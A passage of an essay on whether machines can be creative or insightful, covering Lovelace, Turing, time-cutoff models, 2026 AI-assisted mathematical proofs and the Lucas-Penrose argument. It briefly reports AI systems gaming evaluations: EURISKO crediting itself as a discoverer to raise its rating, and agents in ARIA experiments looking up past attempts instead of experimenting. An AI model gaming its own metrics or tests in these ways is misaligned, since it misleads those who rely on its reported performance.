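If we replace *r* with the imaginary number *ir*, then *r*<sup>2</sup> becomes −*r*<sup>2</sup>, and the area becomes

*r*<sup>2</sup>(π − *A* − *B* − *C*)

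Triangles behave this way in the geometry that Saccheri had rejected, so Lambert suggested that that geometry might hold on a sphere with an imaginary radius. Spheres and imaginary numbers were already familiar, so only the combination was new.

Around 1830, Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently changed Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. They allowed more than one parallel to a given line through a point outside it, and presented the result as a geometry in its own right.

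Hume's four operations cover Lambert's idea fairly well, and nobody doubts that a program can explore the consequences of a set of axioms. When Wolf asks for a machine that invents Go, he is asking for a change of rules. But in geometry, changing the rules was easy. There are only 32 ways to keep or deny each of Euclid's five postulates, and a program could list them instantly. Saccheri had already denied the parallel postulate. Lobachevsky and Bolyai also thought the theorems that followed were worth keeping, which meant giving up the belief that only one geometry was possible. This looks more like judgement than recombination.

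The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins showed in 2006 that one can describe changing the rules as exploring a larger space, where each point is a whole set of rules. If so, a program can search that space too, and Boden's third kind of creativity is open to machines in principle. But the program would also need a way to recognise a good set of rules, since a program with Saccheri's standards would have rejected non-Euclidean geometry after finding it.

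### Can a machine originate anything?

The arguments from Peirce, Popper and Wolf count against a system that only stores facts. Ada Lovelace's much older objection is about machines in general. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She did think it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form. Presumably she would have credited such music to the people who supplied the rules.

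Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe that a machine could originate anything, but that it did not follow that none ever could. He also considered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new, and asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed their teachers planted. He answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines surprised him often, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought it a mistake to assume that someone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

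The reply about surprise is not very strong, since dice surprise people too. The reply about teaching is better, because a critic can answer it only by giving a standard of originality that people meet and machines cannot. If a machine is unoriginal because the rules it follows came from somewhere else, then Einstein might be unoriginal too, because of his genes and schooling.

That standard could be based on how an idea comes about. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, argue that being creative requires a certain kind of process as well as a new product, much as Block argued about intelligence. On this view, a machine might produce an important theory without being creative, but the theory would still count towards ultraintelligence in Good's sense.

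Turing also proposed building a machine that learns as a child does, and expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Lovelace's remark applies much less well to such a machine than to one that carries out instructions its programmer has thought through, because the programmer may know how the machine learns but have no idea what it will come up with.

Lenat's early program EURISKO rated each of its rules of thumb by how much the rule had contributed, and one rule that the program had created itself soon rose almost to the top. Lenat could not see at first what the rule was doing. Whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. This trick was original in a modest sense, since nobody had ordered it or even thought of it, but it was useless despite its high rating.

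## Have AI systems found anything that was not already known?

EURISKO's trick of claiming credit was new but worthless, so it hardly shows that a machine can have important ideas. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he thinks current systems only solve existing problems and do not generate hypotheses of this calibre.

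Nobody has yet run the test with a model strong enough to make it fair. But in 2026 language models helped prove results that nobody had proved before, though people chose the problems.

### General relativity from a 1911 library

Hassabis's test is whether a model trained on nothing written after 1911 could come up with general relativity. If it did, it could not be recalling the theory, because nobody had written it down by then. Extra knowledge could not explain its success either, because it would have the same facts as the many physicists who never found the theory.

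Success would show that a machine can have this kind of imagination, though a supporter of the knowledge view could say that the model had simply organised its knowledge better than most physicists.

The date also makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling freely from a roof would not feel their own weight. He concluded that, within a small region, gravity has the same effects as acceleration. In 1911 he used this principle to predict how far the sun bends starlight, though his figure was half the correct one. The mathematics of curved spaces had also been published. The model would still have to connect that mathematics to gravity and find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years, with some help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann.

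Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity to argue that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, Peirce's term for forming an explanation. He accepts that a model can pick the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms, but denies that it can invent a cause that no text has described (The Decoder, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*). Models learn by reducing the gap between their predictions and the data, and in Einstein's day Newton's theory left hardly any gap. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet. Zahavy thinks a system built to reduce errors would also have proposed a planet.

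But Einstein did have an inconsistency to remove between Newton's theory of gravity and special relativity, which he published in 1905. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. A system that learned from contradictions, as Hinton proposes, could have noticed the inconsistency without any new data.

Zahavy also holds that Einstein's leap depended on mentally acting out a physical sensation, that of falling off a roof. This is hard to test, though Einstein had not had that experience himself. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. One of the most important of these assumptions was in print by 1911, so a training cutoff of 1906 would test his claim better.

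### How the test could go wrong

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a current model to pretend it is an earlier year, such as 1911, does not reliably remove its later knowledge, although this would be the easiest approach.

Disguising the problem may not stop a model from recognising it either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival theories reinterpreted the existing results, as Einstein did with Lorentz's equations. It used five pairs of theories, three from history and two invented. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when it saw the real names and 48 per cent when it did not, about the same as guessing. But it always got relativity right, because the expression (1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>−1/2</sup> is recognisable whatever the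 symbols are called.

Researchers therefore have to train a new model only on old text. This is difficult because copies of old books can contain modern introductions, footnotes and library records. Modern AI transcribes scanned pages more accurately than older software, but sometimes inserts modern facts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model called Talkie whose training text was meant to include nothing later than 1930. The model can still produce the name of the American president in 1936 and some information about the United Nations.

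To check a model's training cutoff, researchers measure how much probability it assigns to descriptions of events from different years. Talkie assigns lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reveals a weakness in this check. Probabilities also fell after 1840 for models whose training text continued past that year, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text. An average over thousands of events could also miss a single leaked page about curved space, which might be all the model needed.

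Teaching the model to answer questions can also let in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of Talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, on answers that used only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people then checked them for knowledge from after 1913.

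The prompt can give away too much even when there is no leak. Asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space supplies the answer. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity gives away less, but it still tells the model which problem is worth working on. Several physicists were working on that problem by 1912, and Einstein had chosen it himself years earlier.

Graders who know general relativity may read it into a vague remark about gravity and motion, so it would be safer to test for a numerical prediction. A good test is how far starlight bends as it passes the edge of the sun. General relativity predicts about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure that a model could have found in writing from 1911. Mercury's orbit is a poor choice, because astronomers had already measured the anomaly and a model could adjust its theory to fit.

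Even a correct prediction might come from luck or an undetected leak, so repeating the test with other discoveries would help. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI systems on whether they can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

### Models trained on old text

Luo and colleagues compared three models on two sets of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. The questions come from ARC, a test unrelated to ARC-AGI. Most have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. In the table, training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

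| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 22 billion tokens | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 55.8% | 35.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4 and 51.6 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the others, because some of the questions use ideas or words newer than their training text. Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions from their own tests closed about half the gap between Talkie and a modern model of the same design.

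Michael Hla, who made GPT-1900, came closest to Hassabis's test. He trained the model on general text, then on physics books and conversations, and then used reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, says its physics texts run up to 1905. By then Max Planck had proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts, and Lorentz had published the equations that Einstein reinterpreted. If that version wrote something that resembled quantum theory or relativity, the idea might have come from its training data. Hla also built a version trained only on text from before 1900, which avoids this problem.

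There is no sign that any of the three models can derive general relativity, and it would be astonishing if one could. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. When a model this weak fails to discover relativity, we learn almost nothing about whether a stronger one could. We would learn far more from a success, provided that the training data contained nothing from after the cutoff.

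In an easier test, Levine and colleagues examined whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to program a digital computer. They showed the models a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new task. In one task, Talkie saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the program that decodes it. It correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model with 100 attempts could also make such a small change by chance. All the models' correct programs were either one line long or slight changes to an example.

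Models trained on old text also seem better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Talkie came top among the models scored by the probability they gave to authentic answers. When models had to write their own answers, as a discoverer must, those trained only on old text could not compete with commercial ones.

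More text would help, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens. They expect this to be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is much weaker than the models that now solve open problems in mathematics. So a model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier may never be as capable as a current one.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another approach, which is to place current models in artificial worlds with hidden laws that no training text can contain. If models found simple theories there but made no comparable advances in real physics, the reason might just be that the remaining discoveries in physics are too complicated or too hard to test. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has run experiments of this kind. In early runs, some AI agents looked for records of previous attempts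 instead of working out the rules from new experiments.

### Open problems

An unsolved problem has no published answer that a model could have already seen, and current models can use their full abilities on it. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, many of which are still open. In the first half of 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve number 1196, which was about 60 years old. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT came up with the main idea and that leading mathematicians verified it. Erdős and his colleagues had posed the problem, and Price chose to give it to ChatGPT.

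Newspapers report models' successes and not their failures, so their coverage does not show how often models succeed. The research organisation Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed budget and 68 Erdős problems that mathematicians had not solved, and the model solved two, or about 3 per cent.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. A computer check can confirm that a result is true, but not that it is important or that its method is new.

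It can also be hard to tell whose idea a result was. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the company is said to have used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars. By its own account, OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to an answer. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were also working on it with AI systems, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route. Some critics accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which it strongly denies. If Buckmaster is right, the result may be new and correct but not good evidence that the agents could have found the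 approach on their own.

A dispute in biology raises the same difficulty. Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped, which could be true even if the Copenhagen group had supplied the most important ideas. To find out how much Claude added, one would have to compare what the group told Claude with Claude's replies.

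### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive result of the year concerns prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula puts the number at about 78,628, an error of 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

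ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

The sum converges only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof also covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge published only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

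A Lean file can still mislead if it proves a slightly different statement, relies on an extra assumption or exploits a fault in the checking program. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, spent a day ruling these out, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Dozens of people compiled the files, and several checking programs accepted the proof. The full statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), adds that two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

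Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but that the finished ones had found no errors.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved that day. It awards the prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. But after so many independent checks, there is little reason to doubt that the proof is correct.

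Claude cannot have memorised a proof that did not yet exist, but what it contributed is less certain. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives one example. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another, and Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity called *X*. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

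This account comes only from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and he published it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The computer checks confirm the proof, but not his account of who thought of what. Still, the account hardly flatters him, and Anthropic had said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

The approach drew partly on existing ideas. IBTimes Australia reports that, according to early reviewers, a core idea is to carry methods from the Weil conjectures over to the integers. These conjectures include a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems, which Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s. Mathematicians had long hoped, without success, to do something similar for the ordinary integers.

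A supporter of the knowledge view can claim the proof as a success, since it draws on many results in modern number theory, including some from fields that Alpöge had not mastered. Claude may have succeeded partly because it knew more of these results than any one person does. But specialists knew the separate fields well, and many had looked for a proof. Someone still had to see which results would work together and supply whatever was missing, as Swanson did on a much smaller scale with fish oil.

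People may also have been able to prove the result without AI. On the same day, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof after nearly 12 years of work without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found the draft credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). If Masullo completes his proof, Claude will have matched human imagination on this problem rather than surpassed it, though in months instead of years.

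### Solving a problem and posing one

People posed all of these mathematical problems. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said in an interview that an AI system would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve existing ones. Wolf similarly demands original questions. By this standard, Riemann showed more imagination in 1859, when he suggested where the zeros lie and left the proof to others.

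The physicist John Sous makes a similar distinction. He expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* He and his colleagues examined 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests, and only 12 contained real errors of physics. Most of the rest had been counted as wrong because of faulty questions or bad marking. But Sous thinks interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, a process he calls "very artistic".

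Solving and posing problems overlap, however, because anyone working on a hard problem has to ask smaller questions along the way, and sometimes needs a new concept. Others had already asked which equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots when Évariste Galois took up the question around 1830. To answer it, he introduced the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists now use to study symmetry. Few people would say he lacked imagination just because he didn't pose the original question.

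Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain something comparable. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they look forward to other mathematicians explaining its new ideas, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Until someone does, nobody can tell whether its 17 million lines contain a concept useful elsewhere or only an argument that works for this problem.

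## Is mathematical insight beyond any machine?

A computer could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because each of its 17 million lines follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. Some philosophers and mathematicians argue that people can also see truths that no fixed set of rules will produce. If they are right, intelligence requires something besides knowledge, and no computer can have it. They base this claim on a mathematical theorem rather than on how well machines have done so far.

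### Intuition and ingenuity

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Mathematicians use intuition when they judge something to be true without conscious reasoning. These judgements are often right, but not always. Mathematicians use ingenuity when they arrange statements or diagrams so that the steps left to intuition are too simple to doubt. For instance, someone may see without proof that each whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, as 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. A detailed proof of this still relies on intuition, but in steps where a mistake is less likely.

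Turing did not explain where intuitive judgements come from. If they are acts of recognition, as Simon thought, a machine could presumably make them too.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can check whether each step of a proof obeys them. Once a mathematician has accepted the axioms and rules, she needs only ingenuity to find the right steps. With unlimited time, she could instead list every possible proof until she reached the one she wanted. Turing called this replacing ingenuity with patience. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any finite set of rules leaves some truths unproved, which ended some mathematicians' hope that such a set could replace intuition entirely.

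Turing asked how much of the work rules could still do. Given a system L, a mathematician can make a stronger system, L<sub>1</sub>, by adding an axiom that L is trustworthy. She can repeat this step to get L<sub>2</sub>, L<sub>3</sub> and so on, combine them all into a system L<sub>ω</sub>, and then continue with L<sub>ω+1</sub>. The labels ω and ω + 1 are ordinals, numbers that extend counting past all the whole numbers. Turing called such a scheme an ordinal logic.

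Turing proved that if every whole number has a certain property, and a machine can check the property for each number, then the statement that they all have it can be proved by stage ω + 1. Fermat's last theorem can be written as such a statement. He called the result "of no value", though, because of how the proof works. Each stage needs a description, and he devised one that gives a contradictory system if even one number lacks the property. The next stage has an axiom that this system is trustworthy, which implies that every number has the property. But nobody can tell that the description is a proper one without already knowing that the statement is true.

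Turing also found that what a complete scheme can prove must depend on how one describes a stage, not only on which stage it is. Intuition was therefore still needed to choose a good description. He made a similar point in a 1940 letter to Newman, quoted by Hipólito (2014) in *Godel on the mathematician’s mind and Turing Machine*, where he wrote that choosing which machine should check one's proofs itself involves intuition. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing’s Centenary*, calls Turing's results equivocal and thinks they may have disappointed him.

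They show that no fixed system can replace intuition. But a machine might have its own intuition. It might adopt a new axiom because the axiom seemed right, and sometimes be wrong.

### What Gödel proved

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that meets three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out.

- The system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
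- A machine can check what counts as an axiom and whether each step follows the rules.
- The system includes a certain amount of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication. Some systems with only addition escape the theorem.

For any such system, F, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that F can neither prove nor disprove. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. He could then write an arithmetical sentence, G, which amounts to "G has no proof in F".

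Suppose F had a proof of G. Checking a proof is only a calculation, so F could also prove that G has a proof in F. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F. Since this is what G amounts to, G is true.

G can't be proved in F, but it can be proved in other systems. Anyone can make one by adding G to F as an axiom, although the new system will have a Gödel sentence of its own.

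### From the theorem to the mind

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines.

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, G, that it cannot prove.
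3. The machine therefore cannot produce G as true.
4. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
5. The person can do something that the machine cannot, so the person is not that machine.
6. The same argument works against any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas argued that adding G to the machine would not answer his objection, because the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a rule for adding Gödel sentences for ever would have one it could not prove, because the rule is part of a formal system. He also thought a random element would not help, because a machine that chooses at random among valid steps stays within F, and one that chooses among invalid steps is not a convincing model of intelligence.

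Turing had already discussed the idea in 1950. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine wins only a "petty triumph", since another machine might have given the right answer. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better, and that a single difference is enough to show that they are not the same. That is a fair reply, but Turing had also objected that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and step 4 of Lucas's argument requires it to be free of them.

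### Can people see that the sentence is true?

Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. A machine can prove this conditional as well as a person can, and so can F itself if it contains slightly more arithmetic. If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. This is Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

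To see that G is true, then, a person must know that F is consistent. This seems easy for some systems, but nobody can do it for every system. For example, one could add Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to the axioms of ordinary arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, ordinary arithmetic can prove that some even number is a counterexample, so the new system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Anyone who could see that this system's Gödel sentence is true would therefore have settled Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

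Lucas accepted that people cannot formally prove their own consistency, but thought they could give good informal arguments for it. He added that we must assume it to be able to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* answers that having to assume something does not make it true. A machine could make the same assumption about itself without proof.

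C. H. Whiteley found a sentence that poses the same problem for Lucas as G does for a machine: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Few people would conclude from this that everyone else has a kind of insight that Lucas lacks.

### A program too long to understand

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by an algorithm they can know to be sound, meaning it never produces a false result.

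The philosopher Hilary Putnam granted that this might follow, but denied that it rules out a computer with all our mathematical abilities. In his 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, he imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book. It might use exactly the rules that mathematicians accept, and people might know that each rule is sound. But if the program was too complicated to understand, nobody could tell that it used only those rules, so nobody could know that it was consistent or that its Gödel sentence was true. Paul Benacerraf had made a similar objection to Lucas in 1967. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the sentence, but he would also have to know that the program was consistent.

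Penrose (1996) admits that people might follow an algorithm they could not know to be sound, but finds this very implausible. Such an algorithm would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our ancestors' survival never depended on answering such questions. He thinks evolution instead gave people a general ability to understand, which no algorithm can capture. But a general ability to learn could also have developed for ordinary purposes and later proved useful in mathematics. His argument from evolution does not rule out that this ability is computational.

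Penrose relies more on another argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers more interesting than the original. A mathematician supposes that a system F contains every method of proof available to people, which she shortens to "I am F". She reasons that her methods are sound, so F is sound. If she is F, then adding the statement "I am F" to F gives another sound system, F′. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true, and F′ cannot prove it. But she has just derived that sentence from "I am F", and F′ contains both that statement and her methods, so F′ can prove it. From this contradiction she concludes that she is not F.

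The argument depends on her certainty that her methods are sound. Chalmers objected that this certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if her methods are restricted to statements that a particular computation never stops, a form that Gödel sentences can take. He described an ideal system that accepts exactly the true statements of this kind and can consistently believe that it does. His example shows that trusting one's own methods need not be contradictory, but it does not show that people know their methods to be sound.

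### Mathematicians who change their minds

People make mistakes in mathematics, and some go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. It took eleven years for anyone to show that the proof was wrong. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it does not apply to a person's beliefs if they contain even one contradiction.

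Putnam had therefore suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, but people reject some statements and drop a contradiction once they notice it. He thought people were fallible rather than inconsistent, and that a machine that corrected its own mistakes would still have a Gödel sentence it could not prove.

Putnam's 1995 review gives a good reason to doubt the last point. If mathematicians change their minds, a program that imitates them must be able to withdraw statements it has accepted, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. For example, a very simple program could start by accepting every statement of the form "every whole number has property *P*", where a machine can check *P* for each number. It would then test the numbers one by one and withdraw a statement if it found a counterexample.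 The statements it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and they include the Gödel sentence of every consistent system.

The program can never tell which of its opinions are final, but Penrose would say that mathematicians can. He argues that their mistakes are correctable and that they measure their work against an ideal standard of proof. Kempe's mistake was corrected, and his ideas contributed to the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. But Putnam pointed out that this shifts the argument from actual mathematicians to ideal ones. An actual brain might run a program even if no program describes ideal mathematics.

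### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas and Penrose did. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody can ever solve.

Suppose that everything people could ever prove in arithmetic is the output of one sound machine. That machine has a Gödel sentence, a true statement that people can never prove. By a theorem that Putnam helped to prove, this sentence is equivalent to the statement that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. The mind could therefore be a machine only if there are some questions about equations that it can never answer.

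Lucas thought Gödel clearly rejected the idea that some problems can never be solved. But Gödel could not reject it on the basis of his theorem alone. He accepted that people might one day discover a machine equal to their mathematical understanding, though they could never know for certain that the machine was sound. According to *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020), logicians since Gödel have agreed that his theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine.

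### What proofs by AI systems count against

Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis does not refute Lucas or Penrose. The proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, so it is a proof within a formal system, and neither denied that a machine could find such a proof. Lucas expected machines to do much of arithmetic far better than people.

The proof does count against the prediction that machines will fail at deep mathematics in practice because they lack insight. It also weakens Penrose's claim that an algorithm with enough mathematical skill is unlikely to come about. Claude's skill in number theory developed when its developers trained a network, without anyone programming in the methods. But the proof does not show that Claude can do everything mathematicians can.

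David Boyer argued in 1983 that a person produces only a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, so a machine could in principle produce the same ones. Lucas replied that he was concerned with what a person could do, not only with what they actually do. No list of theorems could settle what is possible in principle, so if that is Lucas's concern, the many years in which computers were poor at proving theorems were not evidence for his argument either.

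Lucas also conceded that a complicated enough artefact might begin to have a mind of its own, though he would then no longer call it a machine. Good could still have called it ultraintelligent. The concession does not apply to ordinary computers, which follow definite rules however long their programs are. Penrose thinks the brain uses physical processes that no computer can imitate, perhaps in tiny structures called microtubules. If he is right, a device that used the same processes might have insight too.

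Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a computer might still design better machines than people can, because an engineer rarely needs to know whether a Gödel sentence is true. Choosing what to work on matters much more. Turing left this ability out of his account of intuition and ingenuity, but in a footnote he called it "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others".

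## Is judgement more than knowing the rules?

Nobody has written down rules for telling which topics are interesting, and the philosopher Immanuel Kant gave a reason to think that rules alone could never be enough for such decisions. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that no set of rules can tell people how to apply it, because that would require a further rule, which they would also have to apply. He called the ability they need "judgement", and defined it as the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*).

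### A rule for applying rules

The doctor whose patient has been scraping old paint knows a rule for severe lead poisoning, which is to treat it with a drug that binds lead. To apply the rule, she must decide whether this man's poisoning is severe. There might be a second rule that poisoning is severe if the lead has begun to damage the patient's nerves, but she must then decide whether the weakness in his wrist is nerve damage or a strain from the scraping. A third rule might list the signs of nerve damage, but she would still have to decide whether his wrist shows them. If she needed another rule for each decision, she would never finish. Doctors do reach decisions, so they must at some point apply a rule without consulting another.

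Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. However many rules a teacher gives, the pupil must already have the ability to use them. A physician, a judge or a politician may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still blunder when he applies them, either because he lacks the talent or because he has not had enough practice with real cases. Kant called a lack of this talent stupidity. He thought that no school could cure it, and remarked that learned people often suffer from it.

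He thought that examples sharpen judgement, but that they rarely fit a rule exactly, and that students who rely on them may apply the rule as a formula without grasping the principle behind it.

The regress supports only part of this. It shows that applying rules cannot consist entirely of consulting rules, but it does not show that the rest is inborn or that it has to resemble thought. Kant's own remarks about practice suggest that people can learn from cases some of what rules cannot teach them. And a pocket calculator adds 2 and 3 without consulting a rule about how to apply the rule for addition, because the regress stops in its circuits, which simply do the addition. So Kant's argument gives no reason to think that machines cannot apply rules, though it leaves open whether they will apply them well in cases their designers did not foresee.

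Kant held that we apply the concept of a dog by means of a "schema", a procedure that lets the imagination sketch a four-footed animal without depicting any particular dog. This makes judgement depend partly on imagination. But he described the schema as a kind of rule, so something must still apply it. He thought we would hardly ever discover how this works.

### The intellectualist legend

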